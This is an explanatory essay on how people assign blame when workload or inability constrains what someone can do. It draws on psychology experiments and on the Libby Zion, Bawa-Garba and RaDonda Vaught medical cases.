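In the second study, 212 people judged an accident in a mock civil trial. People differ in how much they tend to ignore the constraints that a situation puts on someone, and this tendency helped to predict how negligent they thought the driver was. An overworked nurse's chances in court may therefore depend partly on who is on the jury.

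In *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* (2024), the philosopher Jessica Isserow uses the driving study in an argument about the ethics of blame. She starts from two claims. The first is that circumstances can excuse people, at least partly. In one of her examples, a jogger who has just heard that a relative is ill runs past an old man struggling to pick up his wallet. The jogger is busy making plans and glances past the man without realizing that he needs help. The second claim, which she calls "Blame's Blind Spot", is that we are unreliable at detecting such circumstances in other people's lives. If both are true, we often blame people without good enough grounds for thinking they deserve it, and we often blame them too much.

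Isserow supports the second claim with several experiments. In one, listeners knew that chance had decided whether each speaker argued for or against Fidel Castro, yet they still took the speeches to reflect the speakers' own views. In another, mock jurors inferred guilt from a confession they knew was coerced. Her description of the driving study somewhat overstates its findings. She writes that observers tend to blame the driver when they imagine someone else's accident, but Flick and Schweitzer found no significant difference in how much people blamed the driver's qualities when they imagined a stranger driving and when they imagined themselves driving.

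Isserow considers the objection that people who cite circumstances for their own failures but not for those of others might be judging others correctly and letting themselves off too lightly. She concedes that people may excuse themselves too easily to some extent, but answers that the listeners and the mock jurors were plainly mistaken about other people. She also acknowledges that a 2006 meta-analysis by Malle (a statistical review of many earlier studies) cast doubt on the general idea that people explain their own behavior by circumstances and other people's by character. The pattern did appear for bad behavior, which is the kind that matters for blame.

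The fatigue studies raise another problem for Isserow's argument, which concentrates on failures to notice circumstances. Participants recognized that the characters were tired and thought tiredness made people less helpful, but they gave it no weight. If jurors are like them, a lawyer who proves that the nurse was exhausted will not get her any sympathy. Isserow does mention that people can see a situation clearly and still have unrealistic expectations of how a typical person would cope with it.

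Murray, Krasich and colleagues, in *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, propose one way such expectations could arise. They suggest that people blame a careless person more when they think that person has more control over their thoughts and attention, and that people base this estimate on how much control they feel they have themselves. A well-rested juror might then overestimate how closely anyone could watch a ward at three in the morning.

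Monroe and Malle, who developed the obligation-and-capacity account with Guglielmo, found that people do lower their blame when they get mitigating information. This doesn't contradict Isserow, since people could use an excuse properly when given one and still fail to look for one themselves. It is harder to reconcile with the fatigue studies, in which researchers gave participants the excuse. Perhaps people don't regard tiredness as mitigating, because a tired person can usually still do the task.

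### When the act was impossible

If so, blame should drop sharply when the person could not do the thing at all. The best evidence comes from research on whether "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do. Many philosophers accept this principle. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments to test whether ordinary people agree, and also asked about blame. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character in a story deserved blame for what happened. The table gives average ratings for four of the stories, with about 40 people in each group.

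| What went wrong | Reason | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Walter doesn't collect a friend from the airport | Serious car accident | 1.95 |
| | Clinical depression | 4.49 |
| A playground safety worker leaves broken glass on the ground | Sudden paralysis in his legs | about 2.3 |
| | Panic attack | 4.1 |
| A lifeguard saves only one of two drowning swimmers | They are too far apart | 1.83 |
| A man doesn't save a drowning girl | Sudden paralysis in his legs | about 1.9 |
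| | None: he could have reached her | about 4.3 |

The last two rows are the most direct test, because their stories differ only in whether the man could save the girl. Blame more than doubled when he could. (Buckwalter and Turri also checked whether participants thought he was literally unable to save her, and seem to have swapped the two groups' answers when reporting them.) In another experiment, participants chose among four descriptions of Walter after his car accident, and 97% picked the one in which he was unable to go and not to blame.

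Most participants nevertheless thought that people kept obligations they couldn't meet. For instance, 93% answered that the lifeguard had a duty to rescue both swimmers and was physically unable to do so. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa argued in *Does ought imply can?* (2017) that the wording of the answers had misled people. Someone who picks "obligated, but not able" may be summarizing a story in which Walter makes a promise and then has an accident. When they changed the options so that Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable to go, or not obligated "because" he was unable, the share who said he was obligated fell from 88% to 5%.

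The two teams disagree about duty but got much the same results on blame. In Kurthy and colleagues' version of the lifeguard story, which stressed that nobody else was around to help, the lifeguard's average blame rating was 1.67, and 28 of 42 people gave her no blame. The nurse's defense therefore doesn't depend on which team is right about duty. She can accept that she had a duty to all twelve patients and still expect to be excused if people believe she couldn't have checked them all on time.

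The lifeguard's case is the closest match to the nurse's, because she could have saved either swimmer but not both. Few participants seem to have held it against her that she could have rescued the one who drowned. This is encouraging for an overseer with an impossible workload, since it suggests that people don't always focus on the one task that went undone.

The lifeguard's excuse was easier to defend than the nurse's, though. Both swimmers were visibly about to drown, so anyone could see why she left one, whereas eleven of the nurse's patients got through the night safely. Participants also read an explicit statement that rescuing both swimmers was physically impossible. A juror in the nurse's case would have to work out the impossibility from the figures, and might not make the effort.

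### Disbelief, and earlier choices

The rows about depression and the panic attack show how weak inability can be as an excuse. Buckwalter and Turri wrote that Walter was "not psychologically able" to pick up his friend in one version and not physically able in the other. Only 32% of participants agreed that the depressed Walter was literally unable to go, while everyone agreed that he was unable to in the car accident version. Participants blamed the depressed Walter for missing an airport pickup about as much as others blamed a man who could have saved a drowning girl and didn't. The similarity is striking, but it is weak evidence because the stories and participants differed.

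People can disbelieve an excuse even when it is physical inability. Kurthy and colleagues described the man beside the pond as suddenly paralyzed throughout his body, so that he could not even crawl to the girl. Participants gave him an average blame rating of 2.73, well above the lifeguard's. Eleven of the 41 participants said he was still obligated to save her, and their average rating was 4.91. About half of those eleven seem to have thought that he was frozen with fear and ought to overcome it.

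Other participants looked for something else the person could have done. Those who thought the lifeguard still had an obligation often explained that she should at least try to reach both swimmers. Some said the playground worker should warn the children about the glass, even though Kurthy and colleagues had added that he couldn't speak. An overseer should likewise expect to be asked what else they could have done, and the nurse could answer by pointing to her two phone calls.

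People may also consider how the person became unable to act. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested this with a story about Adams, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until it is too late. Either way, at 11:45 he can no longer get there on time. Cohen's *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* reports that 68% denied that Adams still ought to be there at noon when his car had broken down, while 60% said he still ought to when he had stayed at home on purpose.

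Cohen thinks these answers are about the past. When the philosopher Michael Hannon repeated the second story, 70% agreed that Adams still ought to meet his friend, but 58% of those then said, given a choice of explanations, that he ought to have left earlier. On that reading, people blame Adams for an earlier decision that made the meeting impossible, rather than demanding that he do the impossible. Isserow has a similar example of a driver who doesn't see a child on the road because she is putting on lipstick. Not seeing the child doesn't excuse her, since she chose to distract herself.

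In a later version of the story, Adams has to catch a train to advise a chief executive, and again his car breaks down. Participants rated his blame at about −15 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50. That is low, but well above the minimum, even though the car failed without warning. Cohen takes any rating above the midpoint as a sign that the participant misunderstood. But a participant could reasonably think Adams should have allowed more time, because he needed thirty minutes to reach his seat and left exactly thirty minutes before departure, with a company's future at stake.

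A judge who thinks this way might excuse the nurse for the late check but still blame her for taking the shift, for instance if she had agreed to cover both posts for extra pay.

These experiments give fairly secure support to the idea that inability removes blame, at least when people believe in the inability and can't trace it to the person's own choice. Support for the idea that strain leaves blame in place is weaker, because distraction lowered blame somewhat and because the fatigue studies asked about character, while the others asked about blame for a particular event. None of the experiments compared a tired person, an overloaded person and a person with a manageable job in the same story, with the same question about each. The low belief in psychological inability suggests that people would probably see exhaustion, like the panic attack, as something a determined person could overcome.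 They would probably see having too many patients as more like the distance between the swimmers.

### Who made it impossible?

In the inability experiments, participants never rated another person who had caused the inability. Walter's accident may have been another driver's fault, but no driver appears in the story. Adams's car breaks down, or Adams himself is the cause. The nearest thing to an employer is whoever decided that one lifeguard should cover a remote beach. Participants excused the lifeguard, but nobody asked them about the person who had left her there alone, so it is unclear whether they blamed that person heavily or saw the drowning as nobody's fault. This gap matters wherever someone else limits what an overseer can do, including when a company gives the supervisor of an AI system only restricted choices.

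*Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) measured blame for two people involved in the same accident, one negligent and one innocent. Neither had made it impossible for the other to act. The more participants thought the negligent person had contributed to the harm, the less they blamed the innocent one. The innocent person's contribution did not reduce blame for the negligent one.

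If the same is true of employers and staff, a hospital's negligence would help a nurse whom people already regard as innocent, but might do much less for one they think was careless, who needs the help more. The study also found that ratings of how far each person had caused the harm predicted blame, while ratings of whether they could have controlled or foreseen it did not. This seems to conflict with the large effect of inability in the other experiments. However, the finding comes from a single accident and from comparing participants' own ratings with one another, whereas Buckwalter and Turri changed whether the man could reach the girl and found that blame changed too.

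## The Libby Zion trial and the workload of a hospital intern

In 1995 a New York jury had to judge both an overworked junior doctor and the hospital that had set her workload, a judgment these experiments left out. The lawsuit was over the death of Libby Zion, an 18-year-old college student.

### The night of March 4, 1984

Farber (1988), in *Who Killed Libby Zion?*, reconstructed the night from thousands of pages of testimony at disciplinary hearings. Libby reached the emergency room of New York Hospital at 11:40 p.m. with a temperature of 103.5°F (39.7°C), thrashing in a way the doctors couldn't explain. Her father's physician, Raymond Sherman, discussed her case by telephone and stayed at home. Gregg Stone, a resident (a doctor in specialist training), suspected a virus and suggested a small dose of the painkiller Demerol to stop her shaking. Luise Weinstein, an intern in her first year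 out of medical school, took charge of her care.

Weinstein had started work at about nine that morning, after a day off. During the day she covered for two other interns, and at night she was the only intern in her area, with about forty patients. Her own ward on the third floor was full, so the hospital put Libby on the fifth. Weinstein spent most of the time between 1 and 4 a.m. on Libby's case. She knew that Libby had been taking the antidepressant Nardil and looked it up in the standard drug handbook, but she overlooked a sentence warning that patients had died after combining it with Demerol, which Libby received at 3:37.

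About ten minutes after Weinstein went back downstairs, a nurse found Libby trying to climb over the rails of her bed. The nurse phoned Weinstein, who told her to tie Libby's chest to the bed. Within ten minutes the nurse phoned again and, according to the note she wrote that morning, asked Weinstein to come up. Weinstein ordered a sedative but did not go up. She later testified that she did not recall the request. Libby fell asleep, but at 6:30 her temperature was 108°F (42.2°C), and an hour later she was dead from a cause that nobody has established.

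The figure of forty patients doesn't show that Weinstein's work was impossible, because there is nothing to compare it to. Unlike the invented nurse, she had no fixed timetable of checks, and many of her patients were presumably asleep. What she was doing at a quarter past four matters more, and her own testimony didn't make that work sound impossible. There was no emergency on her ward then. She felt she was needed there after two or three hours away, and because it was her last night on the ward, she wanted to have things ready for the next intern. She said the nurse had not described anything dramatically different from what she had just seen herself.

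William McCormack, an expert witness for the defense, said that every doctor has several patients at once and must judge where best to spend their time. That is a good defense of the intern's choice, but it doesn't show that she was unable to go upstairs. She could also have paged Stone, who had gone to his apartment across the street, or asked the chief resident on duty for help. Farber concluded that she "may well have been overworked" but saw no evidence that lack of sleep had affected her judgment.

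### The father's campaign

Libby's father, Sidney Zion, was a well-connected journalist and a former federal prosecutor. He called the death murder and blamed a training system that left exhausted young doctors unsupervised. At his urging, the Manhattan district attorney put the case before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges.

The grand jury indicted nobody, but it published a report on how hospitals trained doctors. According to Ryan's *Zion v. New York Hospital*, the report's main criticisms were that no senior physician had examined Libby, that the two doctors on duty had each worked for about 18 hours when she was admitted, and that hospitals were keeping trainees at work for as long as 36 hours without relief. The grand jurors wanted the state to limit consecutive working hours and to require experienced doctors to supervise interns in person.

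The state fined the hospital $13,000. It also charged Weinstein and Stone with gross negligence or incompetence. A board heard 33 witnesses and dismissed every charge, but the state's Board of Regents censured the two doctors, and a court finally cleared them of the censures.

Zion's complaint was largely about fatigue, and the evidence for it was poor. A 1996 essay in The New York Review of Books flatly rejects fatigue as the reason for any errors. That is a little too confident, since Weinstein had worked more than 18 hours by the time she overlooked the warning or soon afterward, and experts at the trial disagreed about whether she was short of sleep. The case became famous as a story about sleepy doctors, but the stronger complaint against the hospital was that one beginner had forty patients and little supervision.

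### What the jury decided about the workload

The trial began in November 1994. The defendants were the hospital and four doctors, with no individual managers, whereas a Swiss court later convicted managers over the Überlingen air collision. The Zions sought compensation and punitive damages, which punish conduct much worse than ordinary negligence. They argued that the hospital should pay punitive damages for working its trainees so hard with so little supervision.

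The jury had to answer 48 questions. According to Steve Cohen's *The Lasting Legacy of a Case that was "Lost"* (2014), most had two parts: whether a particular act or omission departed from accepted medical practice and, if so, whether it was a substantial contributing factor in Libby's death. The second part concerns proximate cause, which means a cause connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold someone liable. A defendant owes nothing for negligence that didn't contribute enough to the harm.

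Bensel and Goldberg (1996), in *Reckless or negligent?*, report that the jury found the hospital negligent in the workload it assigned to Weinstein, but did not find that this negligence was a proximate cause of the death. The hospital was therefore liable only vicariously, as the employer of negligent doctors. Bensel and Goldberg were the hospital's lawyers, so they had a reason to stress that the workload was not found to be a proximate cause. But Ryan also reports that the jury found the workload negligent. The two-part questions described by Cohen, who works for the law firm that represented the Zions, explain how the jury could do so without making the hospital directly liable.

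| Conduct | Whose | Negligent? | A cause of the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Demerol | Weinstein, Stone and Sherman | Yes | Yes |
| Not going to Libby or consulting senior doctors when the nurse called | Weinstein | Yes | Reports are unclear |
| Not coming to the hospital | Sherman | No | Did not arise |
| The intern's workload | Hospital | Yes | No |
| The system for training and supervising young doctors | Hospital | No | Did not arise |

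The jurors' reasons for the fourth row are not on record, but the evidence suggests some. Weinstein made her mistake about Demerol while she was concentrating on one patient, with the right book open in front of her. At the disciplinary hearings, one expert after another said they hadn't known in 1984 that the two drugs were dangerous together. The substitution test therefore favors Weinstein, because other competent doctors would probably have made the same mistake. But this doesn't support blaming her workload, because those doctors would probably have made it even with ten patients.

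The workload is a more plausible explanation for Weinstein's failure to go upstairs. But Libby had already received the Demerol by then. If the jurors thought the drug killed her, a visit at half past four mattered only if it could still have saved her. Weinstein had also admitted that nothing urgent was keeping her on the third floor. The jury faulted her, too, for not consulting a more experienced doctor. That would have taken one phone call, and having too many patients was a reason to make it.

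The jurors also had no broken staffing rule to consider, because New York had no limit on residents' hours in 1984. The state had adopted one by the time of the trial, but the forewoman, Janet Dubin, wrote to the *New York Times* that the jury learned of the state's reforms only afterward. The one dissenting juror, Loretta Andrews, wrote that the hospital had met accepted medical standards and that those standards were "woefully inadequate and inferior." Judging a hospital by accepted practice protects it when its bad practices are common, and hospitals everywhere gave trainees long shifts.

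We can't tell from this whom the jurors blamed morally. They had to answer the questions on the verdict sheet, and none of those was about whether the hospital should be ashamed. Dubin wrote that the verdict might have looked very different if the jurors had pursued their own agendas.

Bensel and Goldberg describe another case in which the workload mattered much more. Chem-Bio, a Wisconsin laboratory, misread the Pap smears (screening tests for cervical cancer) of two women who later died of the disease. It paid its technician by the slide, and the technician was reading 47,000 a year, more than four times the rate that the American Society of Cytology recommended. The laboratory pleaded no contest to reckless homicide, so no jury had to decide what caused the errors. Its poor quality controls may also have contributed to the plea. But while Libby's family had only a load figure, the prosecutors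 also had a recognized standard to compare it with and an obvious connection between the workload and the errors, since someone who reads slides that fast has little time to look at each one.

### Who got half the blame

Accounts of the Zion verdict are hard to reconcile. Lerner (2009), in *Libby Zion*, wrote that it assigned equal blame to the hospital and to Libby, who had supposedly concealed that she had used cocaine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sidney Zion dies at 75; journalist spurred work limits for medical residents*, the jury found the hospital, its residents and Libby all partly to blame. The *New York Times*, which Cohen quotes, reported the day after the verdict that the jury had "absolved" the hospital. Ryan's account says in its summary that the jury cleared the hospital, but in its text that the jury found the hospital negligent.

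Most of the confusion comes from mixing up different parts of the verdict. The equal split was between Libby and the people her family was suing, not between the doctors and the hospital. The jury set her damages at $750,000 and halved them because it thought she had taken cocaine and had not given her doctors an accurate medical history. Since the hospital's own negligence had not caused the death, it could owe a share of the remaining half only because of what its employees had done.

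That probably meant Weinstein and Stone. According to the New York Appellate Digest, a New York hospital is generally liable for its employees but not for an independent doctor the patient chose, such as Sherman. The hospital may not be liable for its residents either if they merely carry out the private doctor's orders. Stone said that Sherman had approved the Demerol by phone, which Sherman denied.

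After the trial, Justice Elliott Wilk set aside the finding that Libby was half to blame because the jury had heard improper evidence about drug use. He also cut the damages to $375,000, so the defendants owed the same amount as before. Bensel and Goldberg, Cohen, and Ryan all report both decisions. Cohen adds that Wilk granted a new trial on the cocaine question alone, but the two sides settled instead. None of them mentions any change to the finding on workload.

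The sources also differ, less seriously, on who was the third doctor the jury faulted for the Demerol. Cohen and Ryan's summary both name Sherman, but Ryan's text refers to an intern and two residents, which would not include him.

### Limits on residents' hours

Health officials could limit interns' workload without deciding whether it had killed Libby. If giving each intern forty patients raised the number of deaths on a hospital's wards from ten a year to twelve, the state would have a good reason to forbid it. But a civil jury has to decide whether the workload more likely than not caused a particular death, and the chance that it did would be only one in six. Without further evidence about the night in question, a jury would have to answer no in all twelve cases, including the two deaths that the workload did cause.

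The state's health commissioner, David Axelrod, responded to the grand jury by appointing a committee of doctors, known as the Bell Commission after its chairman, Bertrand Bell. Lees reported at the time, in *N.Y. Would Limit Work Hours, Mandate Patient Monitoring*, that the committee first proposed that doctors outside the emergency room should generally work no more than 16 hours in a row. The rules that took effect in July 1989 were looser. Synapse (1989), a newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that they limited work to 24 hours in a row and 80 hours a week, and required one day off a week and supervision by senior physicians around the clock.

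Weinstein had started at about nine in the morning, so a 16-hour limit would have ended her shift at about one the next morning, roughly when the emergency room phoned her about Libby. A 24-hour limit would have let her work until after Libby died. Bensel and Goldberg point out that all the trainees involved could have worked just as long under the new rules. The limits on hours also did not cap the number of patients per intern, which was the part of Weinstein's job the jury had criticized. The supervision rules were more relevant to that night, since an experienced doctor might have recognized the danger of the two drugs or gone to see Libby.

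Many doctors opposed the reforms. In *A Commentary on the New York State Recommendations for Housestaff Working Hours*, a draft position paper for the Association of American Medical Colleges, Bentley and Petersdorf warned against basing the debate on one death in one hospital. They argued that residents need to follow an illness through its course, and that close supervision would deprive them of practice in making decisions. But they acknowledged that some hospitals used residents to do the work of missing nurses and technicians, because a resident's salary was fixed and the hours were "open-ended." This explains who benefited from the workload better than the jury's findings do.

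Hospitals largely ignored the limits for years. According to Cohen, a 1997 report on violations embarrassed the state into imposing serious fines. In 2003 the body that accredits American residency programs adopted almost identical limits nationwide. Residents said they were less tired and gave better care, while senior doctors complained that they now went home with work unfinished. Researchers at New York Hospital itself compared patients' charts from just before and just after the change. They found longer delays in test results and no difference in the death rate, according to the essay in The New York Review of Books.

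## The convictions of Hadiza Bawa-Garba and RaDonda Vaught

Nobody faced criminal charges over Libby Zion's death. After two later hospital deaths, prosecutors charged Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a doctor in the English city of Leicester, and RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, Tennessee. Juries convicted both women. Both had blamed their hospitals, but for different failings.

### Jack Adcock's day in the hospital

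Jack Adcock was six years old and had Down's syndrome and a repaired heart defect. On the morning of February 18, 2011, his family doctor sent him to Leicester Royal Infirmary with vomiting, diarrhea, shallow breathing and slightly blue lips. He arrived limp and unresponsive. Pneumonia had put him into septic shock, in which the circulation fails and organs begin to shut down, but staff first treated him for a stomach bug. His heart failed at 7:45 p.m., and he died at 9:20.

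*Bawa-Garba v GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018), the Court of Appeal ruling that decided whether Bawa-Garba could remain a doctor, gives the fullest summary of her case. She was a registrar (a senior trainee) and the most senior junior doctor on duty in the Children's Assessment Unit. She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave and had done some on-call shifts since then, but this was her first shift in an acute setting. The unit had 15 places and could not limit how many children it took in. She was also covering the emergency department and a ward, and worked for 12 or 13 hours without a break.

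The hospital's computer system failed that day, which delayed test results and left her without the help of a more junior doctor. The hospital was short of permanent nurses and was using more agency nurses, including Isabel Amaro, who was looking after Jack. According to the defense, Amaro did not observe him properly, turned off his blood oxygen monitor and did not mention his high temperature. Bawa-Garba's lawyer later argued that she had also lacked normal supervision, because the expected consultant (a fully trained specialist) was not routinely there, though another was on call. The High Court ruling in *General Medical Council v Dr Bawa-Garba* (Ouseley, 2018) includes that argument and the longest list of the errors that prosecutors attributed to her. The table lists the main ones with her side's explanations.

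| Error | Her side's explanation |
|---|---|
| At about 11 a.m., she did not recognize shock from Jack's symptoms and first blood gas test. | The signs were subtle, and he seemed to improve after she gave him fluids. |
| She did not look at a noon chest X-ray until 3 p.m. | She was treating other children, including a baby who needed a lumbar puncture, and the nurses did not tell her it was ready. |
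| Jack got no antibiotics until about 4 p.m. | She prescribed them at 3 p.m., and the nurses took another hour to give them. |
| She did not get his other blood results until about 4:15 p.m. | The computer system had failed, and she had tried hard to get them. |
| She did not act properly on those results or raise concerns with the consultant at 4:30 and 6:30 p.m. | At 4:30 she told him about the pneumonia and a raised infection marker, and he had overall responsibility for Jack. |

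Overwork and broken equipment could explain the delays with the X-ray, the antibiotics and the blood results, but they are a weaker explanation for what Bawa-Garba did with information she already had. The first blood gas test showed high acid and lactate, a warning sign of critical illness, about an hour before the busy period she described, from noon to 3 p.m. Simon Nadel, the prosecution's expert, did not think her first diagnosis was negligent in itself, but he thought any competent junior doctor would have recognized shock once the first results came back. At 4:30 the consultant was in the unit and she could have asked him to look at Jack, but she didn't because she thought Jack was much better.

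Neither ruling gives the number of children Bawa-Garba had to see that day, the time each one needed or any recognized limit on a registrar's duties. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether her workload was impossible or only very heavy.

### What the jury had to decide

Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her. They reconsidered after an inquest, and in 2015 she, Amaro and the ward sister stood trial for gross negligence manslaughter. To convict her, the jurors had to be sure that her care fell so far below a reasonable doctor's that it was "truly exceptionally bad," and that it contributed significantly to Jack's death or made him die significantly sooner. Experts put his risk of dying at between 4% and 20.8% when he arrived, and the prosecution argued that he would probably have survived with proper treatment.

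Bawa-Garba's lawyers told the jurors about the computer failure, the nursing shortage and the double shift. But the trial judge, Nicol, told them to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault. He added that they were not there to rank the people who might have played a part in the death. The jurors never saw the hospital's own investigation, which had found many failures, because the prosecution and the defense agreed to leave it out. They convicted Bawa-Garba and Amaro and acquitted the ward sister.

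The verdict is therefore poor evidence of how ordinary people react when they learn that a hospital was overstretched. A juror could have blamed the hospital more than the doctor and still voted to convict her. The hospital's failings could help her only by making her conduct look less bad, for instance if jurors thought a reasonable doctor would also have left an X-ray unread while treating a sick baby.

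Nicol gave both women suspended two-year prison sentences, so neither went to jail. He accepted that the unit was busy, that they had other patients and that they had not been lazy or selfish. But he criticized them for not giving Jack the priority that such a sick boy deserved. That criticism is about how they divided their time, so it could hold even if nobody could have looked after every child properly. The invented nurse with twelve patients didn't know at two o'clock which of them would need her most, whereas Jack had come in limp and his first test results were alarming.

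### Whether the hospital's failings could reduce the penalty

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, then asked a medical tribunal to strike Bawa-Garba off the register. The tribunal's three members, two lay people and a surgeon, suspended her for 12 months instead. Unlike the jury, they had heard a consultant testify that the hospital's investigation had found failings by nurses and other consultants, shortages of doctors and nurses, computer failures, poor handovers, problems accessing data at the bedside and no automatic review by a consultant.

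The tribunal decided that Bawa-Garba's actions fell far short of the expected standard but "took place in the context of wider failings." It also gave her credit for her clean record, for correcting her weaknesses and for almost four years of safe practice after Jack's death, so we can't tell how much the staff shortages alone affected its decision.

The GMC appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. Mr Justice Ouseley reasoned that the jury had heard about most of these failings and had still found her conduct truly exceptionally bad, so the tribunal could not use them to bring her culpability below that level. He also wrote that the failings were the circumstances in which she made her errors and had not caused them: "The holes in the patient's safety net cannot reduce her personal culpability."

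That is a fair point about safety nets, because the lack of an automatic review does not explain why she made the mistake, even if a review might have caught it. A shortage of doctors, however, can cause such a mistake. Ouseley did consider her workload, and he applied something close to the substitution test. He wrote that nobody had suggested the day was wholly out of the ordinary for a trainee in her sixth year, or that her training had not prepared her for it. But he cited no evidence of how other registrars had managed the same unit with the same staff shortages.

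He was also uneasy that nobody had clearly explained why she went so wrong. The GMC itself had told the tribunal that her failings came "out of the blue and for no apparent reason." Colleagues ranked her in the top third of her trainee group, and nobody had raised concerns about her competence before that day or afterward. When a good doctor makes a string of serious errors in one day, the conditions that day are an obvious possible cause. They may not fully explain her errors, since she had just come back from a long absence, and good doctors misjudge patients on quiet days too.

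In August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. Burnett and colleagues held that the hospital's failings had only "peripheral relevance" to her guilt, which depended on her own conduct. The tribunal, however, was deciding what would protect patients and public confidence in future, so it could consider everything that had gone wrong. They added that truly exceptionally bad conduct can vary in degree. An earlier case had put 12 months of actual imprisonment at the bottom of the range for this crime, and the suspended sentence Nicol gave her was lighter still. The tribunal could take the circumstances into account when choosing a sanction, just as he could when choosing a sentence.

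| Who judged | What they had to decide | How they used the hospital's failings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, 2015 | Whether her own care was criminally bad | Heard about many of them, but had to set aside any fault of the hospital | Guilty |
| Trial judge, 2015 | Her sentence | Took into account a busy unit and shared responsibility | Two years, suspended |
| Tribunal, 2017 | Whether she could stay on the register | Counted them in her favor | 12-month suspension |
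| High Court, 2018 | Whether the tribunal was wrong | Could not lower her culpability below what the jury had found | Struck off |
| Court of Appeal, 2018 | Whether the High Court was wrong | Peripheral to guilt but relevant to the sanction | Suspension restored |

The Court of Appeal saved Bawa-Garba's career but did not clear her of any wrongdoing. Her conviction stood because other judges had refused her permission to appeal against it in 2016. Burnett and colleagues held that the tribunal could reasonably choose suspension, not that suspension was the only right answer. Two months before their ruling, the government had announced that it supported removing the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions, as a review of gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare had recommended.

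### RaDonda Vaught and the wrong drug

Charlene Murphey, 75, was a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in December 2017 with bleeding in her brain. On December 26 she went for a scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. Vaught instead injected her with vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used to breathe. Murphey died the next day.

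The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance program, later investigated the hospital. Its *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) gives a timeline. The order for Versed entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. Vaught typed "VE" into the drug cabinet, a computerized machine that dispenses medicines. Versed didn't appear because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and Versed's is midazolam. She then used an override, which lets nurses take drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, and searched for "VE" again. At 2:59 she took out vecuronium.

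A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Vaught told the investigators she had picked the first drug on the list and read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial, but had not checked the name again. Versed comes as a liquid and doesn't need mixing. After the injection she left for the emergency room. At 3:29 staff called an emergency team to the scanner.

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and argued that the override was reckless. On March 25, 2022, the jury convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect. In May the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice a risk that they should have noticed. The jurors chose the lesser form of homicide, apparently because they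 decided that the prosecution had not proved she knowingly ignored a danger. Evidence that nurses often used overrides may have helped her on that point, but it did not explain why she hadn't read the name on the vial.

### Equipment, workarounds and staffing

As journalists reported it, Vaught's defense was about equipment and routine workarounds, not a shortage of nurses. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* quotes her telling the state nursing board that a new electronic records system was causing delays at the cabinets and that the hospital had told nurses to get around them with overrides. Nurses couldn't get even a bag of fluids without one, she said. According to Becker's Hospital Review, she said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days.

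A former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution confirmed that all the hospital's nurses were having delays and could use overrides to get around them. The hospital neither confirmed nor denied that the practice was widespread. Vaught's lawyer also told the jury that Vaught couldn't scan Murphey's armband because there was no scanner on that floor, NewsChannel 5 reported.

Vaught gave a fuller list of causes at a patient safety webinar after her conviction. According to Clark, a journalist who reported on it, Vaught mentioned timing rules that had made her hurry, the new records system and the trouble with the cabinets. She had also been training a new nurse and was talking to him as she took out the drug. Hurry and distraction are only strain cues. She seems to have been the unit's "help-all nurse" that day, a role the hospital defined more clearly after the investigation. Such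 nurses usually have no patients of their own and help colleagues when workloads require it, so the number of patients per nurse would have been a poor measure of her workload that afternoon.

The substitution test gives different results for different parts of Vaught's mistake. If overrides were as common as she said, many of her colleagues would have used one too. It is much harder to believe that most of them would have prepared and injected the drug without reading its name.

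Computer delays may not have been the immediate reason for this override, because the pharmacist had approved Versed ten minutes earlier and Vaught was searching under the wrong name. But they could still have contributed, because a nurse who is used to drugs not appearing will assume that the system is failing again and pay less attention to a warning she has dismissed many times. That would make Vaught's lapse easier to understand, though it is a guess about what she was thinking.

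The hospital could have made the mistake harder to make. By March 2018 it had removed vecuronium from the drugs available by override. That November it changed the cabinets so that nurses had to type "PARA," for "paralyzing agent," to find any such drug by override. With either change in place, typing "VE" on December 26 would not have brought up vecuronium. Vaught also left Murphey unwatched after giving her the drug, and the investigators found that the hospital's medication policies gave no guidance on how, or how often, to monitor patients after giving them a drug.

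### How Vanderbilt avoided punishment

Vanderbilt fired Vaught on January 3, 2018, for not following the "five rights" of medication: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. That month it reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the error publicly, according to a timeline in legal training materials from UTCLE. Vanderbilt did not report the error to state or federal regulators, as the law required. Murphey's death certificate attributed her death to natural causes. WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn't tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reports that a Vanderbilt doctor apparently told the medical examiner's office that she had died of bleeding and that talk of a medication error was hearsay.

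The error came to light only in October 2018, when the authorities received an anonymous tip. Federal investigators found that the hospital's failings put all its patients in immediate danger. That finding could have affected the hospital's Medicare payments, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) accepted the hospital's plan for improvements on November 29 (*Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*, Nashville Medical News, 2018).

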